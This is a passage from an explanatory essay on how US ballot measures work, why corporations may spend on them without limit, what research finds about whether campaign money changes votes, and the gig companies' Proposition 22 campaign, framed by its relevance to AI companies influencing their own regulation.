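# Corporate spending on ballot measures and public control of AI

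## How ballot measures work and who may pay for them

A ballot measure is a proposal that voters decide directly by voting yes or no. In the United States, companies may spend as much as they like to put such proposals on the ballot and to campaign for or against them. The economist John Matsusaka (2025) puts spending on California's ballot measure campaigns from 2000 to 2020 at $4.2 billion, almost three times the amount spent on races for the state legislature. Corporations paid about $2.0 billion of it, or nearly half, while unions paid $647 million and rich individuals $641 million.

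AI developers came to ballot measures late. In December 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a California measure on children's use of chatbots to compete with a stricter one from Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, according to CalMatters. How much control a company gains over its own regulation this way depends partly on how ballot measures work and partly on Supreme Court decisions about who may pay for them.

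### Kinds of measure and where they exist

An initiative proposes a new law or constitutional amendment, and its sponsors qualify it for the ballot by collecting voters' signatures. A veto referendum also needs a petition, but it lets voters keep or strike down a law that the legislature has just passed. Most measures come from legislatures, and almost every state requires a popular vote on constitutional amendments that its legislature proposes. A single ballot can include measures from both the legislature and citizens. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) lists a housing bond from the legislature as Proposition 1 and a citizens' initiative to extend a tax on high incomes as Proposition 3.

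Twenty-six states permit initiatives or veto referendums, by Matsusaka's count. At the local level, 82% of US cities allow initiatives on local law. The United States has never held a national vote on an issue, while Swiss voters decide national questions several times a year.

In California, a successful petition for a veto referendum suspends the law until the vote. This makes the referendum attractive to an industry facing a new rule, because the sponsors gain time even if they lose. One such petition held up a 2022 law against most new oil and gas wells near homes, schools and hospitals. The sponsor dropped the challenge in June 2024, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponent Withdraws Referendum Challenging 2022 Law Prohibiting New Oil and Gas Wells* (2024). Sponsors have only 90 days from a law's enactment to obtain a title, print petitions and file the signatures.

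### One California initiative from filing to vote

California adopted the initiative in 1911, in a revolt against the railroads' hold on its legislature, and has since voted on about 1,300 statewide measures, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?*. For example, a healthcare workers' union sponsored Proposition 40 of November 2026, an initiative that would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires.

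Sponsors begin by sending their text to the attorney general with a $2,000 fee, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies. The California Secretary of State's *2017 Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017) sets out the next steps. The public has 30 days to comment, and sponsors may amend their draft until five days after the comment period ends, as long as they keep to the original subject. State finance officials have 50 days from filing to estimate the cost to government. The attorney general then has 15 days to issue the official title and summary, which must appear on every page that voters sign. Sponsors may therefore wait about two months before they can collect signatures, and they have 180 days from the date of the summary to do so.

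A proposed statute needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8%. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* gives the current figures as 546,651 and 874,641. Both are based on the 10.9 million votes cast in 2022. California Statutes § 9035 uses the last governor's race before the attorney general issues the summary, so the totals will change for petitions summarized after the November 2026 election.

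A constitutional amendment needs the extra 328,000 signatures, but it is harder to change afterward because only another popular vote can alter it. The legislature normally cannot alter an initiative statute either, unless the measure allows it, often through a clause that requires a two-thirds vote or more.

After sponsors submit their petitions, county officials check a random sample of the signatures. Under the California Secretary of State's published rules, a measure qualifies for the ballot without a full count if the sample projects more than 110% of the required signatures, and fails to qualify if it projects less than 95%. If the projection falls in between, officials check every signature. Political Wire's *Proposed California Billionaire Tax Clears Key Hurdle* (2026) reports that the sample for Proposition 40 projected 980,438 valid signatures. That was 112% of the 874,641 required,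 so the measure didn't need a full count.

The measure was still only "eligible" when the announcement came on June 17, 2026. A measure becomes "qualified" when the secretary of state certifies it 131 days before the election, which in 2026 meant June 25. Under section 9604 of the California Elections Code, sponsors may withdraw a measure until 5 p.m. that day. They may also file a withdrawal that takes effect only if the legislature enacts a particular bill in time. The code explicitly mentions "good faith bargaining between competing interests", and a sponsor with enough signatures has the most bargaining power in the weeks before certification.

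The text cannot change after certification. The legislature may hold hearings on an initiative but cannot amend or block it, and voters approve or reject it by simple majority. If two conflicting measures pass, the one with more yes votes prevails, which gives opponents of a measure a reason to sponsor a rival. Proposition 42, a ban on certain new and retroactive taxes on personal assets, was in effect a rival to Proposition 40, the wealth tax. Supporters of the wealth tax raised $33.2 million and opponents $140.5 million, according to Griffiths (2026), in *California Is Spending More on Ballot Measures Than the Rest of America*. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, put $102 million into opposing Proposition 40 and supporting Proposition 42. Voters rejected the tax, as ABC News reported in *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

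### What it costs to reach the ballot

Volunteers almost never collect enough signatures in 180 days, so sponsors hire petition firms, which charge by the signature and raise their rates as the deadline nears. In *Ballot measure signature costs, 2024*, the online election encyclopedia Ballotpedia calculated the cost per required signature by dividing each campaign's petition spending by the number of valid signatures it needed. Petition drives for California's five 2024 initiatives cost an average of $15.08 per required signature and $8.46 million each, and the cheapest cost $7.4 million. In 2016, the averages were $6.20 and $2.9 million.

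Qualifying Proposition 27, a California online sports betting initiative, for the 2022 ballot cost $18.8 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measures cost per required signatures analysis*. In early 2026, the going rate in California was $15 per signature, according to a *New York Times* figure cited in Winger's *New York Times Story on Paid Petitioners* (2026). At that price, gathering the minimum number of signatures for a constitutional amendment would cost about $13 million, not counting the extra signatures needed to replace any that officials reject. That sum keeps most citizens' groups off the ballot but is a minor expense for a large technology company.

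### Why companies may spend without limit

The governing case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money on any ballot question that did not materially affect their property, business or assets. Under the statute, a question solely about taxing individuals never counted as material. Companies risked a fine of $50,000, and their officers risked up to a year in prison. Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, sued because they wanted to campaign in 1976 against an amendment that would have allowed a graduated personal income tax.

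Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a majority of five, asked whether the statute restricted speech that the First Amendment protects, not whether corporations have the same rights as people. Argument over a tax proposal was clearly protected speech, and in his view its value to voters did not depend on who paid for it. Massachusetts therefore had to show that it had a compelling interest and that the law was closely drawn to serve it.

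The state mainly argued that corporate wealth would drown out other voices and destroy public confidence in government. Powell answered that laws against corporate money in candidate elections exist to prevent political debts, where officeholders use public decisions to reward the donors who helped elect them. A vote on a proposed law puts no one in office who could return a favor, and the enacted law reads the same whoever paid for the advertisements. Powell wrote that the risk of corruption "simply is not present in a popular vote on a public issue". He conceded that corporate advertising might well sway the result, but said that persuading people is the purpose of advocacy. He added that voters can take the source of an argument into account, so he accepted that states may require advertisements to identify who paid for them.

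Powell wrote that evidence that corporate advocacy imminently threatened to undermine the democratic process would have deserved consideration, but Massachusetts had produced none. Its voters had rejected the tax again in 1976, even though the state court's ruling had kept all corporate money out of the campaign. Massachusetts also claimed to be protecting shareholders who disagreed with management. The majority thought the statute fit that purpose poorly, because it let companies lobby legislators on the same subjects but banned spending on a ballot question even if every shareholder approved.

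Justice Byron White, joined in dissent by Justices Brennan and Marshall, saw dangers beyond political debts. He argued that states grant corporations limited liability, perpetual life and special tax rules so that they can build up wealth for economic ends, and that a state may stop them from using that wealth to gain an unfair advantage in politics: "The State need not permit its own creation to consume it." He also argued that the amount individuals spend on a cause partly reflects how strongly they believe in it, while the amount corporations spend does not. He cited two ballot measures that failed. In 1972 a committee funded mostly by large corporations spent about $120,000 against an earlier Massachusetts tax amendment, while the only committee in favor spent $7,000. In Montana corporations gave about $144,000 to fight a 1976 measure on nuclear plants, while its supporters collected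 $451.

Powell is right that a law cannot repay a donor, but a governor or legislator who sponsors the measure and raises the money for it can, which weakens his point. White's figures show that spending was grossly unequal, but not that it changed votes, and the 1976 result in Massachusetts suggests that the tax would have lost anyway. The dissent would also have done little to restrain companies that campaign on their own regulation, because the Massachusetts statute allowed spending on questions that materially affected the business. An AI developer could have spent freely under it to oppose an AI safety measure. Only White's broader argument, about corporate wealth dominating the process, would cover that case.

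Three later decisions extended the reasoning. In *Citizens Against Rent Control v. City of Berkeley* (1981), the Court struck down a $250 cap that Berkeley, California, had placed on contributions to ballot measure committees. The Court had allowed limits on contributions to candidates in 1976 to prevent corruption, but it held that contributions to a committee for or against a measure carry no such risk. The city's disclosure rules already let voters see whose money was behind each side.

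In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), a unanimous Supreme Court struck down a Colorado law that made it a felony to pay people to circulate petitions. The Court held that persuading a voter to sign is political speech, and that the ban restricted it by reducing the number of people available to do it. The decision matters to corporate sponsors about as much as *Bellotti* does, because few companies could collect half a million signatures through volunteers. Some states still forbid paying circulators by the signature. Matsusaka finds no reliable evidence that these bans reduce fraud, though they do make it harder to qualify a measure.

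*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) is the best known of these cases but has the least bearing on ballot measures, because it dealt with candidate elections and companies could already spend freely on ballot measures. *Bellotti* had treated candidate elections separately, and one of Powell's footnotes suggested that Congress might be able to prove that independent corporate spending on them created a danger of corruption. The 2010 majority decided that spending not coordinated with a candidate does not corrupt, and it struck down the federal ban on such spending by companies. White had warned in 1978 that *Bellotti* put that ban in doubt. Companies still may not give money directly to candidates for federal office, but they can now spend without limit, independently, to help elect the legislators who will write their rules.

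### The three main vehicles for the money

A company can pay for advertisements itself, but it usually works through a group. The three kinds of group relevant here differ in what they may fund and what they must disclose.

| Vehicle | What it may fund | What it must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot committee | Petition drives and campaigns for or against ballot measures, without limit | Its spending and its donors above a small sum, in regular reports to state or local officials |
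| Super PAC | Unlimited spending for or against candidates, but no gifts to them and no coordination with them | In federal races, its spending and every donor of more than $200 a year, in reports to the Federal Election Commission |
| 501(c)(4) group | Lobbying and ballot measure campaigns that serve its stated purpose; candidate campaigns too, if they are not its main activity | Certain political spending; usually not the names of its donors |

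The super PAC grew out of *Citizens United*. A few months after that decision, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. The 501(c)(4) group is much older than the super PAC and takes its name from the section of the tax code for "social welfare" nonprofits.

A company can also give to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that then gives to a ballot committee or a super PAC, and the public report may list only the nonprofit. Some states, including California, require certain nonprofits that fund ballot campaigns to name the donors who supplied the money.

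## Whether campaign spending changes the result

Unlimited spending gives a company influence over ballot measures only if the money changes how people vote. Until the mid-2000s, most political scientists believed that campaign money could defeat a measure but do little to pass one. Since then, researchers who account for how campaigns choose where to spend have mostly found that money helps both sides. The effects are often only a few percentage points, but that is enough to decide a close vote.

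### The older finding

David Magleby's *Direct Legislation* (1984) and Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan's *Demanding Choices* (1998) reported that money spent against a measure hurt its chances, while money spent in favor had far less effect. Elisabeth Gerber, in *The Populist Paradox* (1999), found that business groups gained little or nothing by spending to pass initiatives, though citizens' groups seemed to do better. Arthur Lupia and John Matsusaka reviewed this literature in 2004 and concluded that heavy spending in favor of a measure "had a minimal impact".

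Most of these researchers used a version of the same regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. *How Much Does Money Matter in a Direct Democracy?* (de Figueiredo 2005) sets out the equation. The yes share of the vote equals a constant, plus a coefficient times the money spent in favor, plus a second coefficient times the money spent against, plus terms for the type of measure and election, plus an error term for unmeasured factors. The coefficient on opposition money was usually negative and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to produce it. The coefficient on supporters' money was indistinguishable from zero and often slightly negative.

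*Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser 2010, published in a journal in 2011) shows the same pattern in a simple analysis of 329 California measures from 1976 to 2004. An extra $1 million spent against a measure was associated with a 4.1-percentage-point fall in its chance of passing. The same amount spent in favor was associated with a rise of 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. These amounts are in 1982–84 dollars, so $1 million then is about $3 million today.

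If the older finding were right, companies could use their money to protect existing law but not to write new law. An AI developer could defeat a safety initiative but would waste its money on an initiative of its own. It was therefore unclear why sponsors kept paying for yes campaigns. Gerber surveyed 156 interest groups and found that many backed measures for reasons other than passing them, such as sending a signal to legislators or responding to their own members. In 1982, the law professor Daniel Lowenstein had suggested a simpler explanation, that the measures with the most money behind them were less popular to begin with.

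### The strategic spending problem

Suppose one measure starts with 60% support. Its sponsors spend $1 million, and it passes with 60%. Another measure starts at 42%. Its sponsors spend $20 million, which raises support by 5 points, and it loses with 47%. Someone who looked only at spending and results would see that the more expensive campaign finished 13 points lower and wrongly conclude that spending reduces support.

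Sponsors of ballot measures look at polls and spend heavily when they expect a close or losing vote, so it is a mistake to treat their spending as random. Economists call this endogeneity, and in this setting it is the strategic spending problem. In candidate elections, donors often give to likely winners to gain access to them later. A ballot measure offers no such access, so nobody has a reason to pay for advertisements for one that is sure to pass.

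To check whether sponsors behave this way, de Figueiredo and colleagues took 34 California initiatives from 1998 to 2004 for which the Field Poll had asked voters' opinions about three months before the election. Sponsors spent about $250,000 more for each percentage point closer the poll was to an even split. Opponents' spending did not follow the polls in this way. The researchers' explanation is that initiatives usually lose support during a campaign, so opponents can wait to see how far support falls before they spend. Opponents did spend more when costs were concentrated, with initiatives that put costs on only one to three industries drawing about $15.4 million more in opposition spending than those with small or widely spread costs.

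This difference between the two sides could produce the older finding by itself. Supporters strategically spend their money on measures in trouble, which hides its effect. Strategic spending distorts the estimate for opposition money much less.

Some of the older studies also pooled initiatives with measures from the legislature, which makes cheap campaigns look successful. In California, measures from the legislature needed two-thirds of both chambers to reach the ballot, so they tended to be uncontroversial. They attracted an average of $478,406 in support and 70% of them passed, while initiatives attracted an average of $3.6 million and 43% passed.

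### Comparing counties within California

In *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?*, the economist Thomas Stratmann (2006) compared places instead of whole measures. He used data on television advertising for and against 18 California measures from 2000 to 2004 in five media markets, the areas within which households receive the same stations.

His equation predicts a county's yes vote on a measure from the number of advertisements each side aired there, plus constants, called fixed effects, for each measure and each county. The constant for a measure accounts for its popularity across the state, so an unpopular measure with heavy advertising no longer counts as evidence that advertising fails. The constant for a county accounts for its residents' general readiness to vote yes. The equation therefore tests whether a measure did better than expected in counties where its supporters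 advertised more than expected.

*The Effectiveness of Money in Ballot Measure Campaigns* (Stratmann 2005) estimated that 100 extra advertisements for a measure raised its share of a county's vote by 1.2 percentage points, and that 100 extra advertisements against it lowered that share by 0.6 points. The 2006 article, which covers the same period, also concludes that supporters' campaigning is at least as effective as opponents'.

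De Figueiredo considers these effects quite small because 100 more advertisements would be a large increase for the average county, which saw 428 in favor of a measure and 190 against. But the total effect of advertising matters more to a sponsor than the effect of 100 more advertisements. If every advertisement had the same effect, television would have gained the average yes campaign about 5 points and the average no campaign about 1 point, and many measures pass or fail by less than that.

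A more serious objection is that the fixed effects don't fully remove the bias from strategic spending. They account for each county's general willingness to vote yes and each measure's overall popularity, but not for a particular county's liking for a particular measure. A Republican county, for example, may be eager to cut taxes and just as eager to reject a tax increase. If sponsors of a tax cut advertise most where they already have sympathizers, or where they expect a close result, the estimate is still biased. The ideal remedy would be a separate constant for every combination of county and measure, but that would make the effect of advertising impossible to estimate.

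Stratmann partly addressed this by separating liberal measures from conservative ones, using the *Los Angeles Times*'s voting recommendations. The results were similar, and each dollar in favor appeared nearly three times as productive as a dollar against. Separating the measures this way helps with taxes but not with issues like gambling or term limits, on which conservative counties may disagree with one another. Television also made up only 38% of the groups' spending, so the study leaves out mail, canvassing and most other campaigning.

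### Predicting the money from what industries stand to gain

de Figueiredo and colleagues kept whole measures as their unit but looked for a source of variation in spending that had nothing to do with a measure's popularity. Economists call such a source an instrument. It must affect how much a campaign spends, and it must have no other route to the result.

Their instruments describe what an initiative would do to industry. For 137 California initiatives and veto referendums from 1976 to 2004, the three researchers separately rated the economic gains and costs over five years, on a scale from negligible to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They also recorded whether the gains and the costs would go to one to three industries, to many or to none, and used the median of their three ratings. Proposition 70 of 2004, which concerned tribal casinos, is an example of a very large gain for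 one industry. An industry with that much at stake will raise a lot of money, but it can't vote, so the researchers argue that its stake can influence the result only through the campaign.

They first predicted each side's spending from these ratings and other features of the initiative and the election. They then estimated how the chance of passing varied with predicted instead of actual spending, allowing for how widely ordinary citizens would share the benefits and costs. They used the square root of spending because each further dollar presumably has a smaller effect.

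Supporters' spending now showed an effect. At average spending levels, an extra $100,000 in favor raised an initiative's chance of passing by about 1.45 percentage points, and an extra $100,000 against lowered it by about 1.93 points. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The $100,000 is about $300,000 in today's money.

The instruments are weak, however. An F statistic measures how well a regression predicts, and economists commonly want a value of at least 10 for the instruments alone. The regressions that predict spending here have F statistics of only about 2, even with all the other variables included. Instruments this weak can make the final estimates badly wrong and make them look more precise than they are.

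It is also doubtful that industry's stake affects the vote only through money. The researchers expected initiatives with narrow benefits to start out unpopular, and they cite early polls showing 26% support for Proposition 31 of 2000, on insurance claims, and 21% for Proposition 64 of 2004, on business lawsuits. If voters dislike narrow benefits as such, then industry's stake, the instrument, affects the result through that dislike as well as through spending. This flaw would probably make supporters' money look less effective than it is, so it doesn't explain away the finding, but it makes the exact figures hard to trust.

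The result also depends on how the researchers set up the test. When they predicted the size of the yes vote instead of whether the initiative passed, opponents' money had a significant effect across all 137 initiatives, but supporters' money did not. The two sides' effects became nearly equal only after the researchers dropped the 35 initiatives that won or lost by more than 65 to 35. Neither side's money had a significant effect in presidential election years. The researchers guessed that national campaigns drown out the measures in those years. For initiatives from 1990 onward, the effect of supporters' money was positive but not significant.

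The early polls provide a simpler check that does not depend on the instruments. Supporters outspent opponents by more than two to one on 16 of the 34 initiatives with polls, and average support for those 16 fell from 55% to 50% by election day. Opponents outspent supporters by the same ratio on 11, and average support for those fell from 51% to 40%. Spending in favor apparently slows the usual decline more often than it increases support, so a sponsor needs an early lead large enough to survive some decline. Initiatives that passed had started with an average of 57% support among decided voters. Opponents may choose to spend against initiatives that they expect to lose support anyway, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

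### Advertising since 2010

Pello Aspuru and Cristian Navarro, economists at the Spanish research center CEMFI, studied more recent television data in a preliminary draft, *Ballot measures, political advertising and contribution caps* (2023). They examined the 50 measures with the most television advertisements in even-numbered years from 2010 to 2020, a period that includes the much larger campaigns of recent years. Unlimited spending on ballot measures dates from *Bellotti*, not from *Citizens United* as they suggest.

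The study's design relies on media markets that cross state lines. Three California counties and part of a fourth belong to the Reno, Nevada, market. Campaigns on California measures buy less advertising there because most of the audience can't vote on them. Neighboring California counties, whose residents may be much the same, belong to markets inside the state and receive far more. The number of advertisements shown in a border county therefore depends largely on where Nielsen, the audience research company, drew the market boundaries, and less on what a campaign thinks of the county.

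The equation predicts each county's yes share minus its no share from the number of yes advertisements minus the number of no advertisements. It also includes a constant for each measure and the county's vote in the last presidential election, whose effect can differ by measure. Letting that effect differ addresses much of the tax-cut objection to Stratmann's work, since a Republican county can favor one measure and oppose another.

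Across 727 observations from border counties and their neighbors, airing 1,000 more advertisements than the other side was associated with a gain of about 1.1 percentage points in the margin. In the full sample of 2,640 observations, the gain was about 0.8 points. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a 1.1-point gain requires only about 0.55% of voters to switch.

These effects are far smaller per advertisement than Stratmann's. In the border counties, 100 advertisements in favor added about 0.04 points to the yes vote, compared with 1.2 in his study, and 100 against subtracted about 0.07 points, compared with 0.6. One likely reason is that Aspuru and Navarro chose the most heavily advertised measures of the decade, and a voter who has seen the same message dozens of times has little left to learn from it. The studies' designs also differ, so this saturation may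 not explain the whole gap.

In the border counties, "no" advertisements were about twice as effective as "yes" advertisements, the reverse of Stratmann's finding. In the full sample, the two were nearly equal. It is still unclear which side gets more for its money. Aspuru and Navarro warn that border counties may not resemble the rest of a state, that their equation assumes every advertisement has the same effect, and that it does not account for how each campaign responds to the other.

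### A randomized experiment in Oregon

An experiment avoids the strategic spending problem because the campaign's recipients are chosen at random. For *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, Rogers and Middleton (2012) worked with Defend Oregon, a political committee that planned to mail voting guides to most households in the state before the 2008 election. The committee supported four of the twelve statewide measures on the ballot and opposed the other eight.

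The researchers selected 700 small and medium-sized precincts with 320,921 registered voters. They randomly assigned 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive nothing, then compared the official results. Households that the committee targeted got an average of 1.2 guides. The guides were progressive, moderate or conservative in tone, depending on what a commercial database predicted about the household's politics.

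The guides shifted the margin in the committee's favor by 2.5 to 6 points on ten of the twelve measures. They had no detectable effect on the other two, which hardly anyone contested and which only about 20% of targeted households read about in their guides. Turnout did not change, and with one slight exception, the number of people who left a measure blank did not change either, so the guides must have changed how people voted. After an adjustment for precincts' past voting, the guides added 3.3 and 4.2 points to the margins of the two contested measures that the committee supported, about as much as they took from the measures it opposed.

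Measure 61, on mandatory prison sentences, lost by about 2 points statewide, and Measure 64, on political use of funds collected with public resources, lost by 1 point. In the experiment, the guides had lowered the margin on each by about 5 points. The committee mailed the same guides to the rest of Oregon, and if they worked equally well there, both measures would have passed without them.

Rogers and Middleton assumed $0.75 per mailing and calculated that Defend Oregon paid only $1.84 for each net vote on each measure. Another mail campaign in Oregon that year, about a senator's position on abortion, cost $40 per net vote. Seven donors supplied 80% of Defend Oregon's budget, which made it the kind of group that Gerber had thought gained nothing from spending, one with money but few grassroots supporters.

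This is the most reliable evidence that a ballot campaign can change a result, but it comes from a kind of campaign with unusual advantages. Most of the guides looked like neutral summaries. One piece of mail covered many measures, which spread its cost. Oregon votes entirely by mail, so people could fill in their ballots at home with the guide beside them. A company that runs television advertisements about a single measure has none of these advantages.

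### Why arguments against a measure may persuade more

The Oregon experiment showed similar effects for both sides, but many campaign professionals expect opponents to have an advantage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Californians have historically voted no when they had doubts about what a proposal would do. If that is right, opponents only have to create doubts, which supporters then have to resolve.

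Joshua Dyck and Shanna Pearson-Merkowitz tested arguments for and against ballot measures in two survey experiments, published in 2019. PoliSciData's *Why Initiative 'No' Ads Work Better on Voters* reports that arguments against a measure consistently produced more no votes, while arguments in favor had little impact. The researchers attribute this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. They reject the usual explanation, a bias toward the status quo, because people started out neutral and turned against a measure only after hearing the case against it. If they are right, a measure with no organized opposition should keep much of its early support.

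Complexity also seems to help opponents. LSE's *Restrictive ballot access laws reduce the technical complexity of initiatives* describes a "confusion penalty", in which voters tend to skip technical proposals or vote no. Rules for AI systems could easily incur this penalty, whether a company or its critics wrote them.

By contrast, an experiment by Richards (2011) found that advertisements for California's Proposition 2 of 2008, a farm animal welfare initiative, raised people's willingness to pay for cage-free eggs more than opposing advertisements reduced it. Willingness to pay was a stand-in for votes, and it is a rough one. Supporters of this initiative could also run negative advertisements, about animal suffering. Still, the result suggests that the advantage depends partly on which side has the more alarming story.

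Survey experiments separate the effect of an argument from the effect of money, which comparisons of real campaigns cannot do. But participants answer right after reading a single message, without the weeks of competing messages that voters see. The size of an effect in a survey is therefore weak evidence of how many votes a campaign could change.

### Votes in Switzerland

Almost all the American evidence comes from places where the government stays out of the campaign. In Switzerland, the government recommends a yes or no before every national vote and explains its position in an official booklet. The parties issue recommendations too. If voters follow these cues, campaign money should matter less.

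*Can't buy me votes?* (Jaquet, Sciarini and Gava, 2021) examines 323 Swiss national votes from 1981 to 2019. Switzerland bans political advertising on television and radio and, in the period studied, did not require campaigns to disclose their spending, so the researchers counted newspaper advertisements. To allow for strategic spending, they estimated how each vote was likely to go from the combined electoral strength of the parties that agreed with the government, which campaigners can also see when they decide what to spend.

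The national data still showed an effect only for spending by the government's challengers. For 60 votes from 2013 to 2019, however, the researchers had advertisements from more than 60 newspapers and could compare the 26 cantons, as Stratmann had compared counties. In this comparison, spending helped both sides. An extra 1,000 francs spent in a canton by the government's side raised the government's share of the vote there by about 0.05 points, while the same amount spent by challengers lowered it by 0.09 points. Average spending per canton was 41,000 francs on the government's side and 16,100 francs on the challengers' side.

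The more the government's allies outspent their opponents, the less they gained from each additional franc, though the effect never fell to zero. The results were the same for initiatives as for votes on laws and amendments from parliament. Which parties supported the government mattered much more than either side's advertising. Jaquet and colleagues conclude that spending is only a minor factor where parties lead the campaign.

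They expect party recommendations to be similarly decisive elsewhere in Europe, but they tested only Swiss votes. In their comparison of spending across countries, campaigns spent 0.87 francs per registered voter on the 2016 Brexit referendum, 1.76 francs on Denmark's 2000 vote on the euro, 2.20 francs on a 2009 Swiss vote on free movement with the European Union (counting only newspaper advertisements and posters), and 4.88 francs on California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage. Campaigns in California spend more, and voters there get weaker cues from government, so the Swiss estimates probably understate how much spending can affect results there.

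### What the estimates imply for a nine-figure campaign

The county comparisons, the instrumental-variable estimates, the border counties, the Oregon experiment and the Swiss data have different weaknesses, but they all suggest that spending by either side affects the vote and that it rarely passes a measure most voters dislike. This evidence comes mostly from campaigns with ordinary budgets. In the California data of de Figueiredo and colleagues, 88% of initiative campaigns spent less than $5 million and only 2% spent $20 million (about $60 million today) or more. Even in 2024, the average statewide measure attracted $8.28 million from both sides together, according to Ballotpedia's *State ballot measure campaign finance analyses*.

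Estimates from that range give unrealistic results outside it. A team led by Caitlin McMurtry of Washington University in St. Louis analyzed 448 statewide measures in 34 states from 2010 to 2024. WashU's *Health-related ballot measures more likely to pass* reports that each additional $1 million in opposition spending was associated with roughly 8–10% lower odds of passing. For a measure with an even chance of passing, $10 million in opposition would reduce that chance to a plausible 26–30%, but $100 million would imply a chance of less than one in 4,000, which is implausible. The university's release mentions adjustments for other factors but no correction for strategic spending, so even the $10 million estimate may partly reflect which measures opponents choose to fight.

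The effect of each extra dollar must shrink at some point, but nobody has measured how fast it shrinks between $20 million and $200 million. The averages also don't show what happens when the other side has little money to respond. Proposition 71, the stem cell research bond on California's 2004 ballot, provides limited evidence. An early poll showed it ahead 45% to 42%. Supporters spent $35 million and opponents less than $625,000, and it passed with 59.1% of the vote. Some undecided voters would have voted yes without the advertisements, so the campaign did not cause the whole gain.

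The methods that deal best with strategic spending are also poorly suited to very large campaigns. The county and border-county comparisons give each measure its own constant, which absorbs anything that reaches the whole state equally, such as online advertising, endorsements and news coverage that the campaign generates. Researchers can then estimate the effect of somewhat more television advertising in one county than in another, but not the effect of the whole campaign. The gig companies' 2020 campaign for Proposition 22, for example, left no part of California untouched to serve as a comparison.

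New America, a think tank, reached a similarly qualified view in a 2026 report based on campaign finance data, academic research and interviews. According to the report's summary in The Living Library, money matters especially in getting a measure onto the ballot, but it "does not reliably determine outcomes". The statistical studies miss much of that earlier influence because they compare only measures that qualified. They leave out initiatives that sponsors never filed because they could not pay for signatures or expected an opponent with $100 million to spend.

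## Gig companies at the ballot box

In November 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, an initiative that Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies wrote and paid for. It let the companies keep treating their drivers as independent contractors when the legislature, the attorney general and the courts were trying to make the drivers employees. The companies spent about $200 million, labor unions spent at most about $20 million opposing the initiative, and it won 58.6% of the vote. Elsewhere, Uber, Lyft and Airbnb have lost campaigns in which they also far outspent their opponents.

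### The law and the court order

Since the early 2010s, Uber and Lyft had classified their drivers as contractors, which spared the companies overtime pay, unemployment insurance and other costs of employment. The California Supreme Court's 2018 *Dynamex* decision made that classification much harder to defend. It held that a worker is a contractor only if the hiring company can prove three things, now known as the ABC test: the worker is free from the company's control, does work outside the company's usual business, and has an independent business of the same kind. The second condition is the hardest for a ride-hailing company to meet, because driving passengers is its usual business. In 2019 the legislature wrote the test into statute with Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), which took effect in January 2020.

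Gig companies tried to negotiate an exemption from AB 5 before they turned to voters. According to the news site IVN, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill without one on September 18, 2019, and the companies' campaign filed its initiative on October 29. The California Secretary of State's *Proposition 022* (2020) shows that DoorDash, Lyft and Uber had each contributed $30 million by October 30.

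The companies also kept classifying drivers as contractors. In May 2020, Attorney General Xavier Becerra and several city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft, and on August 10 a San Francisco judge ordered both companies to treat drivers as employees while the case continued. Uber and Lyft had asked him to wait for the November vote, but he refused, writing in his *Order on People's Motion* that they were "not entitled to an indefinite postponement of their day of reckoning." Lyft said it would stop operating in California at the end of August 20. That day an appeals court suspended the order, as HR Dive (2020) reported.

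The California Court of Appeal upheld the order on October 22, less than two weeks before the election. Its ruling, *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2020), kept the order suspended until at least 60 days after the case returned to the trial court. If Proposition 22 failed, Uber and Lyft would therefore probably have to reclassify their drivers within months.

### What drivers gained and gave up

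Under Proposition 22, drivers are contractors as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept any particular trip, or stop them from working for competitors or in other jobs. In exchange, companies must pay at least 120% of the local minimum wage for "engaged" time, which runs from accepting a request to completing it, plus 30 cents a mile, adjusted for inflation. They must also provide accident insurance, though with less coverage than workers' compensation. *Proposition 22* (2020), the state Legislative Analyst's Office's neutral analysis for voters, also lists background checks, safety training and a 12-hour daily limit on driving for any one company.

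Drivers who buy their own health insurance through the state exchange can get a subsidy worth 82% of an average basic premium if they average 25 engaged hours a week for a single company, and about half that at 15 hours. Hours for different companies are counted separately, so a driver who splits 30 hours evenly among three apps gets nothing.

Drivers lost the overtime pay, paid sick leave, rest breaks, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation that AB 5 would have given them. Cities and counties lost much of their power to add their own protections. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that standard employee benefits and protections usually make up 20% of employee costs, so the companies could save a lot.

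The pay guarantee is less generous than it sounds because it covers only the time a driver is engaged. California's minimum wage in 2020 was $13 for larger employers, and 120% of that is $15.60. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that drivers spent about a third of their time waiting for requests. A driver who was engaged for two-thirds of each hour was guaranteed $10.40, or 80% of the minimum wage, plus mileage payments meant to cover the cost of the car. The campaign advertised a guarantee of "at least $21 per hour", which a driver would reach only by covering 18 miles in an engaged hour and counting the whole mileage payment as income.

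Researchers at UC Berkeley estimated before the vote that the guarantee came to $5.64 an hour after waiting time and expenses. Uber and Lyft disputed this and commissioned another study, which put earnings at $25 to $27, according to KQED's *Prop. 22 Explained*.

### The campaign

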